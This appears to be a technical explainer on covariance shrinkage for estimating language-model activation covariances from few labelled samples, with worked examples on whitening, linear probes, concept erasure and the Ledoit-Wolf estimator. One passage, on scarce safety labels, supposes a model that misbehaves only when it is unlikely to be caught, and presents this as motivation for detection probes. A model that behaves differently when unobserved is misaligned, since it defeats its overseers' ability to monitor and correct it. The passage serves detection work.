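# Covariance shrinkage for language-model activations when samples are few

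## Activation covariance and the tools that use it

Covariance shrinkage is a statistical technique for estimating a covariance matrix from few samples. A covariance matrix is a square table, with one row and one column per quantity, that records how the quantities vary together. In interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, the quantities are activations, the intermediate numbers that a language model computes between its input text and its output. Several standard tools for detecting a concept in a model, removing it, or pushing the model towards it require the covariance matrix of these activations, and usually its inverse as well. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but a researcher may have only a few hundred labelled texts, and a covariance matrix computed directly from so few samples has no inverse. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of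 that matrix and a simpler one, and the result can be inverted.

### From texts to activation vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden size. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the residual stream, a running total that starts as the token's input embedding. Each attention and feed-forward block adds its output to this total, and the activation vector is the total after the chosen layer.

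Developers choose d when they design the model, and anyone who studies the model later cannot change it. A wide vector lets the network carry a lot of information about a token at once. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists a hidden size of 4,096 for a recent open model with 48 layers.

To collect activations for a concept, a researcher gathers texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, runs the model on each, and keeps one vector per text. Sadeghi and Becker use true and false answers to trivia-like questions for truthfulness, and positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They keep the vector at the last token, which can depend on everything before it. Others average over all the tokens, as *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) does to tell human from machine writing. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With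 a Handful of Positive Examples*, try both, along with a maximum and a weighted average. An average over a long text generally varies less than the vector at a single token, so a covariance matrix estimated from one kind of vector may not suit the other.

### Means, covariances and labels

The procedure yields n vectors of length d, each with a label. The mean of the vectors is the vector of their coordinate averages. The mean difference δ is the mean over texts with the concept minus the mean over texts without it.

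The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The population covariance Σ holds the true values of all these quantities, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ],

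where x is a random activation vector, μ its true mean and E the expectation. Nobody observes Σ. The sample covariance S puts the n collected vectors in place of the expectation and their average in place of μ. (Some formulas divide by n − 1 in place of n, to correct for the estimated mean.)

The sample covariance S is close to the true covariance when there are few dimensions and many samples. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, Feucht (2026) draws 800 points from a two-dimensional distribution with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8. The sample estimates are 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88. The ratio of dimensions to samples, c = d/n, is 2/800 in this example. Matching that ratio at d = 4,096 would take about 1.6 million samples.

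Class labels let researchers compute two more matrices. One is the within-class covariance, which measures how activations vary around their class means. Researchers subtract the class mean from each vector, then pool the residuals across classes because each class often has very few examples. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) argues for pooling on the grounds that separate estimates for each class degenerate when a class has two examples.

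The cross-covariance relates activation coordinates to labels. If the label is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the cross-covariance is a single column of d numbers equal to π(1 − π)δ, where π is the share of texts with the concept and δ is the mean difference. For balanced classes, this is δ/4. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this column is zero exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, a condition they call linear guardedness.

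The covariance of all the activations equals the within-class covariance plus π(1 − π)δδᵀ, the spread due to the classes having different means. If the means of two balanced classes are 2 units apart along some direction, the total variance in that direction exceeds the within-class variance by 1.

### Eigenvalues and whitening

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that keeps its direction when the matrix multiplies it. The matrix only scales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. A d by d covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace divided by d is the average variance τ. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

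The four activation vectors (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), from an imaginary model with d = 2, have mean (0, 0). Each coordinate has variance (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. The covariance matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). It maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to itself, so its eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals of the plane, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. Its condition number is 4/1 = 4.

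Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no correlations remain. It divides the data along each eigenvector by the standard deviation in that direction, which is the square root of the eigenvalue. Here the standard deviation is 2 along the first diagonal and 1 along the second, so (2, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (1, −1) is unchanged. The whitening matrix is Σ^(−1/2), with rows (0.75, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). The four whitened vectors are the corners of a square, each coordinate has variance 1, and the covariance is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.

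Whitened data stays white when rotated, so infinitely many matrices whiten the same data. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that each of them equals Σ^(−1/2) followed by a rotation or reflection, and proves that Σ^(−1/2) itself, often called ZCA or Mahalanobis whitening, changes the data least in mean square. Belrose and colleagues use this version. Multiplying by the full inverse Σ⁻¹ applies it twice, which divides the data's component along each eigenvector of Σ by the eigenvalue rather than its square root.

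Neither operation is possible when an eigenvalue is zero. If the sample had contained only (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the variance along the second diagonal would be 0, and the matrix would be singular, meaning it has no inverse. The pseudo-inverse avoids this problem by inverting the nonzero eigenvalues and leaving the rest at zero, which removes anything along the second diagonal from the calculation. That is harmless if the activations never vary in that direction, but not if they do and the sample missed it.

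### What probes, erasers and steering directions need

A linear probe detects a concept from a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation vector. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), its closed-form version, computes the weights from the inverse within-class covariance and δ. A concept eraser edits activation vectors so that linear classifiers can no longer recover the concept. LEACE, the eraser of Belrose and colleagues, uses the cross-covariance and a whitening matrix built from the covariance of all the activations. To shift a model's output towards the concept, researchers add a vector called a steering direction to the activations while the model runs. The plain version is δ, which needs no covariance matrix, while adjusted versions multiply δ by a stabilised inverse of the within-class covariance.

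Whether a tool needs the inverse of the activation covariance depends more on its method than on its purpose. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares five ways of locating a concept, and only LDA and LEACE need that inverse. Logistic regression learns its weights by optimisation and never forms a covariance matrix. Of the other two methods, one uses only the class means and the other uses only the cross-covariance.

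However, a shortage of data also affects logistic regression. When d exceeds n and a hyperplane separates the two classes, many weight vectors classify the training texts perfectly, so the labels alone do not determine which one training finds. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, as the penalty on large weights goes to zero, the trained probe approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes. This direction may differ from the LDA direction.

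### Why inversion is the delicate step

Suppose the activations have a true variance of 0.1 along some direction, but the sample estimate is 0.01. The inverse covariance then weights that direction by 1/0.01 = 100 instead of 1/0.1 = 10, which is ten times too much. Whitening uses the square root of the inverse, so it overweights the direction by a factor of about 3.2. The same absolute error, 0.09, in a leading eigenvalue of 4 would change its inverse by only about 2 percent.

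A two-dimensional example shows how underestimating a small variance affects a probe. Suppose the within-class variances along two eigenvectors are 1 and 0.1, and the difference between the class means, δ, has components 1 and 0.1 along them. Multiplying δ by the true inverse covariance gives weights of 1 and 1, so the probe direction is 45 degrees from the first eigenvector. If the second variance is estimated as 0.01, the weights become 1 and 10, and the angle increases to 84 degrees. The probe then depends almost entirely on the direction in which the class means differ least.

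In a study of embeddings for code search, *Isotropy Matters* (2024) describes the same problem in whitening. Eigenvalues close to 0 have very large inverse square roots, so the transformation amplifies noise. To counter this, the paper adds a constant, here called the ridge λ, to every eigenvalue before inverting. In the example above, a ridge of 0.1 would raise the true variance to 0.2 and the mistaken one to 0.11, reducing the overweighting from a factor of 10 to 1.8. It would also reduce the correct weight from 10 to 5.

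Whether a ridge of 0.1 is large or small depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance τ of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. The same constant could dominate the first model's covariance and barely change the second's, so they state the ridge λ in multiples of τ.

### Corpus-scale and label-scale samples

The covariance of all activations at a layer is easy to estimate well because it requires only unlabeled text, which is plentiful. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE on 2²² tokens, about 4.2 million, and can update the covariance as activations arrive, without storing them. They also needed labels for the concept they erased, part of speech, but an automatic tagger supplied one for every word. ROME, which edits single facts in a model's weights, likewise uses 100,000 sampled vectors, as Feucht notes. With this much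 text, n can be many times d.

Labels for subtler concepts are harder to produce. For *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), people wrote contrasting sentences for abstract concepts such as betrayal, and a language model expanded the set. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes a collection of about 16,000 machine-generated concepts with few examples of each. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) included a pair of sentences only if several models agreed on the label, yet about 72 percent of the pairs for one concept had their labels reversed.

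Examples of the concepts that matter most to safety may be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim consider a developer who has thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a handful of it misbehaving, either because training mostly worked or because the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. They simulate this with spam emails, using as few as 1 to 10 positive examples against 1,750 negatives. Adding positives generated by a language model helped when it doubled the number of positives, but performance fell when there were ten or twenty times as many as at the start.

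The table gives the ratio c for each of these samples. The models differ in hidden size, so every row uses d = 4,096 to make the ratios comparable.

| Sample | n | c = d/n |
|---|---|---|
| *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, one concept | 40 | 102 |
| *MetaSteer*, one concept | 144 | 28 |
| *Geometric Evolution Maps*, one concept | 500 | 8.2 |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim, spam with 10 positives | 1,760 | 2.3 |
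| Belrose and colleagues, part of speech | 4,194,304 | 0.001 |

c matters much more for a covariance than for a mean because a covariance has many more unknowns. At d = 4,096, a mean has 4,096 entries, but a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones. Five hundred activation vectors contain only about 2 million numbers. Naowarat and colleagues use separate sets of examples to locate a concept, to train the probe that checks the result, and to test that probe. Splitting the data this way is good practice, but it leaves fewer examples for estimating the covariance.

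Some studies also use small samples when they don't need labels. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) computes activation covariances from 200 prompts and finds between 57 and 63 directions of appreciable variance in a Llama model with d = 4,096. It treats the remaining directions as inert. But 200 vectors, one per prompt, span at most 199 dimensions around their mean, so at least 3,897 of the 4,096 directions would have looked inert whatever the model did.

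A researcher with few labels can sometimes estimate the covariance from a large corpus and use the labelled texts only for δ. This works if the corpus activations vary in the same way as the labelled ones. Activations pooled over every token of web text may be a poor substitute for activations at the last tokens of short true and false statements, and the within-class covariance of those statements can be estimated only from the statements themselves.

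## How the sample covariance fails when samples are few

### Directions with no estimated variance

A sample covariance S computed from 500 activation vectors in 4,096 dimensions has at least 3,597 eigenvalues equal to zero. The vectors' deviations from their sample mean sum to zero, so they span at most 499 dimensions, and the sample variance is zero in every direction perpendicular to all of them. In general, S computed from n vectors has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. The within-class covariance for two classes has at most n − 2, because it uses a separate mean for each class.

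This limit holds for any distribution of activations, and the activations may well vary in all of the other 3,597 directions. A different sample of 500 texts would miss a different set of directions. If the true variance is the same in every direction, a vector independent of the sample has, on average, 12 percent of its squared length within the sample's span. The pseudo-inverse removes the other 88 percent.

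S overestimates the variance within the span of the centered samples. Dividing by n − 1 makes the trace of S correct on average, so its 499 nonzero eigenvalues have the same expected sum as the 4,096 true ones. If every true variance is 1, the nonzero eigenvalues average 4,096/499, or about 8.2.

### How far the eigenvalues spread

Collecting more samples than dimensions gets rid of the zeros, but the remaining eigenvalues are still wrong. *An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) credits the basic result to Marchenko and Pastur, who in 1967 worked out where the eigenvalues of S fall when d and n are both large. In the simplest case, the coordinates are independent with variance 1, so that Σ = I and every true eigenvalue is 1. As d and n grow with c = d/n held fixed, the sample eigenvalues settle into the density

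f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πcx) for a < x < b,

where a = (1 − √c)² and b = (1 + √c)².

When c is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between a and b. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, state that the largest eigenvalue converges to b and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue converges to a.

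At c = 0.5, which means 8,192 samples when d = 4,096, the eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91. The condition number is about 34, although the true one is 1. With n = 500, the nonzero eigenvalues run from 3.5 to 14.9, so no eigenvalue is close to the true value of 1. In a plot of these eigenvalues, the activations would appear to occupy a 499-dimensional subspace with four times as much variance in some directions as in others, although the true distribution has no such structure.

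The individual entries of S are much more accurate than its eigenvalues. With 8,192 Gaussian samples, the estimated variance of any one coordinate has a standard error of √(2/n), or 1.6 percent of the true variance. The same is true of any direction that a researcher fixes before looking at the data. But the leading eigenvector of S is whichever direction in the 4,096-dimensional space has the most variance in this particular sample. In that direction, small errors in the 8.4 million distinct entries of S combine to raise the estimated variance 191 percent above the true value.

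The spread of the sample eigenvalues shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Including any zeros, their mean is 1 at every c and their standard deviation is √c. With ten samples per dimension, the condition number is still 3.7. For the 4.2 million tokens that Belrose and colleagues used to fit LEACE, the formula gives a range of 0.94 to 1.06, which is close enough to 1 for most purposes. However, the formula assumes that the tokens are independent draws, and neighbouring tokens are not.

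### What happens to the inverse

The inverse of S is too large on average, even though S itself is correct on average. Two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, but their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33. Spreading the eigenvalues apart therefore inflates the inverse. For Gaussian data the inflation has an exact formula. If m = n − 1 and S has m as its divisor, then

E[S⁻¹] = m/(m − d − 1) · Σ⁻¹, provided that m > d + 1.

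At n = 2d the factor is about 2. At d = 4,096 it is 11 with 4,506 samples, 41 with 4,200, and 2,050 with 4,100. For large d and n the factor is close to 1/(1 − c).

Cosmologists often face this problem because they estimate covariances from a limited number of simulations. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* brought the formula to their attention, and they now routinely multiply the estimated inverse by the reciprocal, (n − d − 2)/(n − 1), which they call the Hartlap factor. The correction applies only when n exceeds d + 2, so *Cosmological constraints from neighbor-density-weighted marked correlation functions* (2026) keeps d low by sorting its measurements into a small number of bins. Language-model activations have no bins to merge, but researchers could project them onto fewer dimensions and lose whatever lies outside those dimensions.

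A correction of this kind multiplies the whole inverse by one number, so it changes quantities that have a scale, such as distances and uncertainties. It does not change the direction of a probe or the condition number. *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) separates the bias of the inverse from its random error, which remains after the Hartlap correction and requires another adjustment to the final uncertainties.

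For a probe or a steering direction, the random error does the damage. Suppose again that Σ = I, and multiply a fixed vector v by S⁻¹. The right answer is v, since the true inverse is also I. The eigenvectors of S point in random directions, so v has about the same squared component along each of them. The part of S⁻¹v that lies along v is then the average of 1/x over the sample eigenvalues x, and the squared length of S⁻¹v is the average of 1/x² (taking v to have length 1). Under the Marchenko–Pastur law these averages are 1/(1 − c) and 1/(1 − c)³. The squared cosine of the angle between v and S⁻¹v is the first average squared, divided by the second:

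cos² = 1 − c.

With twice as many samples as dimensions, S⁻¹v is 45 degrees away from the correct direction, and with ten times as many, it is still 18 degrees away. Getting within 5 degrees at d = 4,096 takes about 540,000 samples.

### Why the error peaks at n = d

As n falls towards d, the lower edge of the spectrum, (1 − √c)², falls to zero, and the reciprocals of the smallest eigenvalues grow without limit. When n is less than d, S has no inverse. A researcher can still use the pseudo-inverse, but it turns an eigenvalue of 0.0001 into 10,000. The pseudo-inverse amplifies noise the most when n is just below d, because S then has few zero eigenvalues and many tiny ones.

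With still fewer samples, the tiny eigenvalues disappear. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue rises to 0.17 at n = d/2 and to 3.5 at n = 500. We can explain this rise using the n by n matrix of inner products between the centred samples, divided by the same number as S. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S, and *Spectral analysis of the Moore-Penrose inverse* (2015) derives much of its theory of the pseudo-inverse from known results about this smaller matrix. A few hundred random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so the matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, which is safe to invert. When the number of vectors approaches the number of dimensions, each new vector lies almost entirely within the span of the others, so the matrix is close to singular.

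For c greater than 1, the same calculation gives the direction error of the pseudo-inverse, with a squared cosine of (c − 1)/c². The table uses d = 4,096 and Σ = I, and its last column is the cosine between a fixed vector and that vector multiplied by the inverse or pseudo-inverse of S.

| n | c | Nonzero eigenvalues | Share equal to zero | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0% | 0.95 |
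| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 0% | 0.71 |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 0.002 to 3.82 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 4 | about 0% | 0 |
| 3,700 | 1.1 | 0.003 to 4.21 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.17 to 5.83 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 8.2 | 3.5 to 14.9 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 40 | 102 | 83 to 124 | 99% | 0.10 |

A researcher with 3,700 texts who relies on the pseudo-inverse would get a better direction by discarding half of them. Even so, the cosine never exceeds 0.5 on this side of the peak, and it declines again below n = d/2 because the samples span less of the space. At n = 500, just projecting v onto the span would give a cosine of 0.35, so nearly all the error there comes from missing directions rather than from inversion. The example is also a harsh test for any covariance estimate because leaving v unchanged would have been exactly right, whereas it causes error when the true variances are very unequal.

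Simulations in *Reviving pseudo-inverses* (2024) also show that estimation is difficult when n is close to d. The paper estimates two quantities that describe how the pseudo-inverse behaves in large samples. The estimates were already accurate at n = 100 when c was above 2, but needed more data when c was between 1 and 2.

The pseudo-inverse has no simple Hartlap factor. When Σ = I, the pseudo-inverse's average size is about 1/(c(c − 1)), which is 59 times too small at n = 500 and far too large when n is just below d. *Reviving pseudo-inverses* credits the exact mean to Cook and Forzani (2011), who had to assume that Σ is a multiple of the identity. Imori and von Rosen (2020) obtained only lower and upper bounds on the mean for an arbitrary Σ.

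### When a strong direction is detectable

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the flat case is incomplete. The standard next step is Johnstone's spiked covariance model, in which a few eigenvalues of Σ, the spikes, differ from a flat background of ones. If one direction has variance ℓ greater than 1, we want to know whether an eigenvector of S will point towards it.

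In work that first circulated as a preprint in 2004, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp threshold at ℓ = 1 + √c. They worked with complex-valued Gaussian data and c no greater than 1, and conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein proved it for real data, for many distributions besides the Gaussian, and for every c. Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to (1 + √c)², exactly as if the spike did not exist. Above it, one sample eigenvalue separates from the rest and converges to

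ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1).

At ℓ = 1 + √c this expression equals (1 + √c)², the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues. A spike is therefore visible only if it pushes an eigenvalue above that edge.

Baik and Silverstein compared these limits with simulations. They drew 2,000 Gaussian vectors in 1,000 dimensions from a distribution with three unusual variances, 0.1, 3 and 4. The theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 0.044, 3.75 and 4.67, and they observed 0.044, 3.78 and 4.59. With only 200 vectors in 100 dimensions, they observed 0.040, 3.55 and 4.66. Variables that take only the values −1 and 1 gave similar results. The formulas describe infinite dimensions but are already fairly accurate at 100.

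The weak direction in this experiment has a true variance of 0.1 but a sample eigenvalue of 0.044, so inverting S gives it a weight of about 23 instead of the correct 10. Baik and Silverstein prove that when there are fewer samples than dimensions (c > 1), a variance below the background has no effect on the limiting sample eigenvalues. The spectrum of S then contains no sign of weak directions, though the true inverse gives them the most weight.

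### How accurate a detected direction is

Even a spike above the threshold yields an eigenvector that points partly the wrong way. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give the limiting squared cosine between the true direction and the estimated one for c up to 1:

cos² = (1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

*Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise* (Leeb and Romanov, 2018) states the same formula for any positive c, using ℓ − 1, the variance above the background. For ℓ = 10 and c = 8.2, the numerator is 1 − 8.2/81 = 0.90 and the denominator is 1 + 8.2/9 = 1.91, so the squared cosine is 0.47 and the angle is 47 degrees. The table gives other values of ℓ for 500 samples in 4,096 dimensions, where the threshold is 3.9.

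| True variance ℓ | Sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9 | 0 | 90° |
| 5 | 15.2 | 0.16 | 66° |
| 10 | 19.1 | 0.47 | 47° |
| 100 | 108 | 0.92 | 16° |
| 1,000 | 1,008 | 0.99 | 5° |

These variances are multiples of the background variance, so if the background variance is 0.01, the threshold is 0.039. An uneven background changes the formula for the threshold, but Seong, Hong and Jung (2026) describe the same behaviour in that case in *Augmented James-Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions*. They also show that an estimated spike direction becomes perpendicular to the other true spikes in the limit, so with large samples, the estimates don't mix the strong directions with one another. The error consists of small contributions from thousands of background directions.

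Detecting a direction takes far fewer samples than estimating it well. *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) shows that a direction with variance ℓ is detectable when the sampling ratio c is below (ℓ − 1)². At d = 4,096, a direction with a variance of 10 is detectable from 51 samples onwards, but raising the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions to 0.9 takes about 4,600. A direction with a variance of 1.1, slightly above the background, needs more than 400,000 samples to be detectable.

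*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for fixed n and d the transition at the threshold is not sharp, and there is only a rising probability that the leading eigenvector is no longer aligned with the true direction. A spike slightly above the threshold may therefore appear in one sample of texts and not in the next.

Correcting only the eigenvalue still overstates the variance, because the estimated eigenvector is also wrong. Inverting the formula above recovers ℓ = 10 from the sample eigenvalue of 19.1, but the estimated eigenvector is 47 degrees off. The true variance of the activations along it is 10 × 0.47 + 1 × 0.53, or about 5.2, so using 10 would overstate it by a factor of nearly 2. Donoho and colleagues find that the best replacement eigenvalue depends on how one measures the error of the covariance matrix, and for squared error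 it is this 5.2.

Improving the direction itself requires information from outside the sample. Seong and colleagues assume that a researcher can name a subspace of a few dimensions that contains part of the true direction, for instance because a related dataset has similar leading eigenvectors. They then shrink the part of the estimated eigenvector that lies outside that subspace. By their formula, if half the squared length of the true direction lies in the subspace, the squared cosine in the ℓ = 10 example rises from 0.47 to 0.65. If the subspace is irrelevant, the method reverts in the limit to the ordinary eigenvector. For activations, a large unlabelled corpus could supply the subspace, as long as the researcher chooses the subspace without using the labelled texts.

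### What a small sample still determines

Some properties of Σ can be estimated well from very little data. For 500 Gaussian samples in 4,096 dimensions, the trace of S has a standard error of 0.1 percent if all the variances are equal, because errors in different directions cancel. They cancel less when the variance is concentrated, so the standard error rises to about 3 percent if one direction holds half of the total variance, and to about 6 percent in the worst case, where one direction holds all of it. Heavy-tailed activations would increase these errors.

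The variance along any one direction is also accurate to about 6 percent, as long as the direction was chosen independently of the errors in S. For Gaussian data this includes the mean difference δ, even when δ is computed from the same texts as S, because the class means are independent of the within-class covariance. A researcher with 500 texts can therefore report with some confidence how much the activations vary along δ. They can be less confident about Σ⁻¹δ, because it depends on how δ relates to every other direction, including the 3,598 in which the estimated within-class variance is zero.

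The sample covariance locates directions with more variance more accurately. Five hundred samples locate a direction with 1,000 times the background variance to within about 5 degrees, but cannot locate one with 3 times the background variance at all. No choice of eigenvalues can recover a direction that the sample missed, but a good choice can stop the inverse from treating that direction as if it had little or no variance. The simplest such choice is shrinkage, which pulls every eigenvalue of S towards the average variance τ. This average is the trace divided by d, and even a small sample estimates the trace well.

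## Shrinking toward a simpler matrix

### The linear shrinkage estimator

Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with a weighted average,

Σ̂ = (1 − γ)S + γT,

where the target T is a simpler matrix and the intensity γ is a number between 0 and 1. The usual target is the identity matrix times the average variance, T = τI with τ = tr(S)/d, which has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The Python library scikit-learn uses this form in scikit-learn's *scikits.learn.covariance.LedoitWolf*.

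With this target, Σ̂ has the same eigenvectors as S. Each eigenvalue s of S becomes (1 − γ)s + γτ, which moves it a fraction γ of the way towards τ. The trace stays the same because τ is the average of the eigenvalues. Every eigenvalue of Σ̂ is at least γτ, so Σ̂ has an inverse for any γ above 0, however few the samples.

The four activation vectors used earlier to illustrate whitening have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 1, so τ = 2.5. Shrinking with γ = 0.5 gives 3.25 and 1.75, and the condition number falls from 4 to 1.9. If the sample contains only (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, so τ = 4 and the same γ gives 6 and 2. The variance of 2 along the direction (1, −1) comes entirely from the target, since the two vectors don't differ in that direction.

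### Deriving the best intensity

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, choose γ to minimise the expected squared Frobenius error, which is the sum of the squared errors in all the entries of the matrix. They divide it by d so that the identity matrix has size 1 in any dimension. Two quantities determine the answer:

V = E‖S − Σ‖²/d, the variance of the sample covariance, and

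B = ‖T − Σ‖²/d, the squared distance of the true covariance from the target.

The error of the shrunk estimate is a weighted sum of the errors of its two ingredients:

Σ̂ − Σ = (1 − γ)(S − Σ) + γ(T − Σ).

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. If T is a fixed matrix, the cross term averages to zero because S is correct on average. The expected error is then

(1 − γ)²V + γ²B.

Its derivative with respect to γ is −2(1 − γ)V + 2γB. Setting this to zero gives

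γ = V/(V + B),

and the error at this γ is VB/(V + B). The sample covariance alone has error V, so the best γ is also the proportion by which shrinkage reduces the error. At γ = 0 the derivative is −2V, which is negative whatever the target. A small enough amount of shrinkage therefore reduces the expected error even when the target is poor.

Shrinkage trades off bias against variance. S is right on average but differs from sample to sample, so its error is all variance, while the error of a fixed target is all bias.

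For a multiple of the identity, νI, the squared distance B is the average of (λᵢ − ν)² over the true eigenvalues λᵢ. B is smallest when ν is their mean, which is why the target uses the average variance. B is then the variance of the true eigenvalues. In practice τ is estimated from S, so the target is not quite fixed, but Ledoit and Wolf prove that this makes no difference in the limit of large n and d.

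### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose that half of the 4,096 eigenvalues of Σ are 0.5 and the other half are 1.5. Their mean is τ = 1 and their variance is B = 0.25. For Gaussian samples, the entry of S in row i and column j, written in the eigenvector basis of Σ, has variance λᵢλⱼ/n off the diagonal and 2λᵢ²/n on it. Adding these up gives

V = [(tr Σ)² + tr(Σ²)]/(dn).

Here tr Σ is 4,096 and tr(Σ²) is 5,120. With n = 500, V is 8.19 and the best intensity is 8.19/(8.19 + 0.25), or about 0.97. With n = 40,960, V falls to 0.10 and the best intensity falls to 0.29.

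| n | c | Error of S (V) | Best γ | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2 | 8.19 | 0.97 | 0.243 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.071 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

At n = 500, the error of S is more than six times the squared size of Σ, which is 1.25 on the same scale, so a matrix of zeros would be a better estimate. Nearly all the error comes from the off-diagonal entries, which are each small but number almost 17 million.

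With 500 samples, shrinkage reduces the error from 8.19 to 0.243, but the target alone has an error of 0.25. Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from replacing S with the target, and the samples contribute very little beyond the value of τ. At n = 40,960, the error after shrinkage is well below that of either S or the target alone.

When the variance is not concentrated in a few directions, V is approximately cτ², so the best shrinkage intensity is about c/(c + B/τ²). This intensity rises as samples become scarcer and falls as the true variances become more unequal relative to their average.

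At n = 500, the shrunk eigenvalues are much closer together than the true ones. They are 0.97 in the 3,597 directions where S has no variance, and between 1.06 and 1.44 in the others, where the sample eigenvalues run from about 3.2 to 16. The shrunk estimate's condition number is about 1.5, compared with a true value of 3. Ledoit and Wolf saw the same pattern in simulations that varied the spread of the true eigenvalues. The condition number of S was 3 to 10 times larger than the true one even for small spreads, and the shrunk estimate's was 2 to 5 times smaller than the true one.

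They argue that an estimate's eigenvalues should be less spread out than the true eigenvalues, because the true variance along an estimated eigenvector is closer to average than the corresponding true eigenvalue, as in the earlier example of a single strong direction.

Linear shrinkage uses the same γ for every eigenvalue, including large ones that S may estimate well. Nonlinear shrinkage adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

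### Adding a ridge is the same operation

Adding a ridge λ to every eigenvalue of S gives the shrunk matrix multiplied by a number:

S + λI = ((λ + τ)/τ) · [(1 − γ)S + γτI], with γ = λ/(λ + τ).

Shrinkage of γ corresponds to a ridge of λ = τγ/(1 − γ), so a ridge equal to the average variance τ corresponds to γ = 0.5, and a ridge of 9τ to γ = 0.9. The best γ under Frobenius error corresponds to a ridge of τV/B, which in the example above is about 33τ with 500 samples and 0.4τ with 40,960.

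The effect of a fixed ridge depends heavily on the model. With the average variances that Sadeghi and Becker report, a ridge of 0.1 is equivalent to γ = 0.91 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and to about 0.00003 or less in Gemma-3-12B-it. Some programs add the ridge to the sum of squared deviations instead of their average, in which case the ridge must be divided by n before applying the formula.

The extra factor (λ + τ)/τ changes the scale of quantities computed from the matrix, but not the direction of a probe, the eigenvectors or the condition number. When λ = τ, the factor is 2, so the ridge inverse is half as large as the shrinkage inverse. A steering vector computed from it is then half as long, unless the researcher normalises it, and whitened activations are smaller by a factor of √2.

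The name comes from ridge regression, which adds a constant to the same kind of matrix when fitting a linear predictor. *Regularized Discriminant Analysis, Ridge Regression and Beyond* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2010) establishes a general relationship between ridge regression and discriminant analysis with a regularised covariance.

### How shrinkage differs from truncation

Truncation also avoids dividing by tiny eigenvalues. It inverts only the largest eigenvalues and sets the rest of the inverse to zero. The pseudo-inverse is the mildest version, because it discards only the eigenvalues that are exactly zero.

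Truncation and shrinkage treat weak directions in opposite ways. In the earlier example, a direction with a sample variance of 0.01 got an inverse weight of 100 when the correct weight was 10. Truncation changes that weight to 0 if the cutoff is above 0.01 and leaves it at 100 if the cutoff is below. A ridge of 0.1 changes it to 9.1. Under shrinkage, the weight changes smoothly with the sample eigenvalue and never exceeds 1/(γτ), but it is always largest in the directions where S has the least variance.

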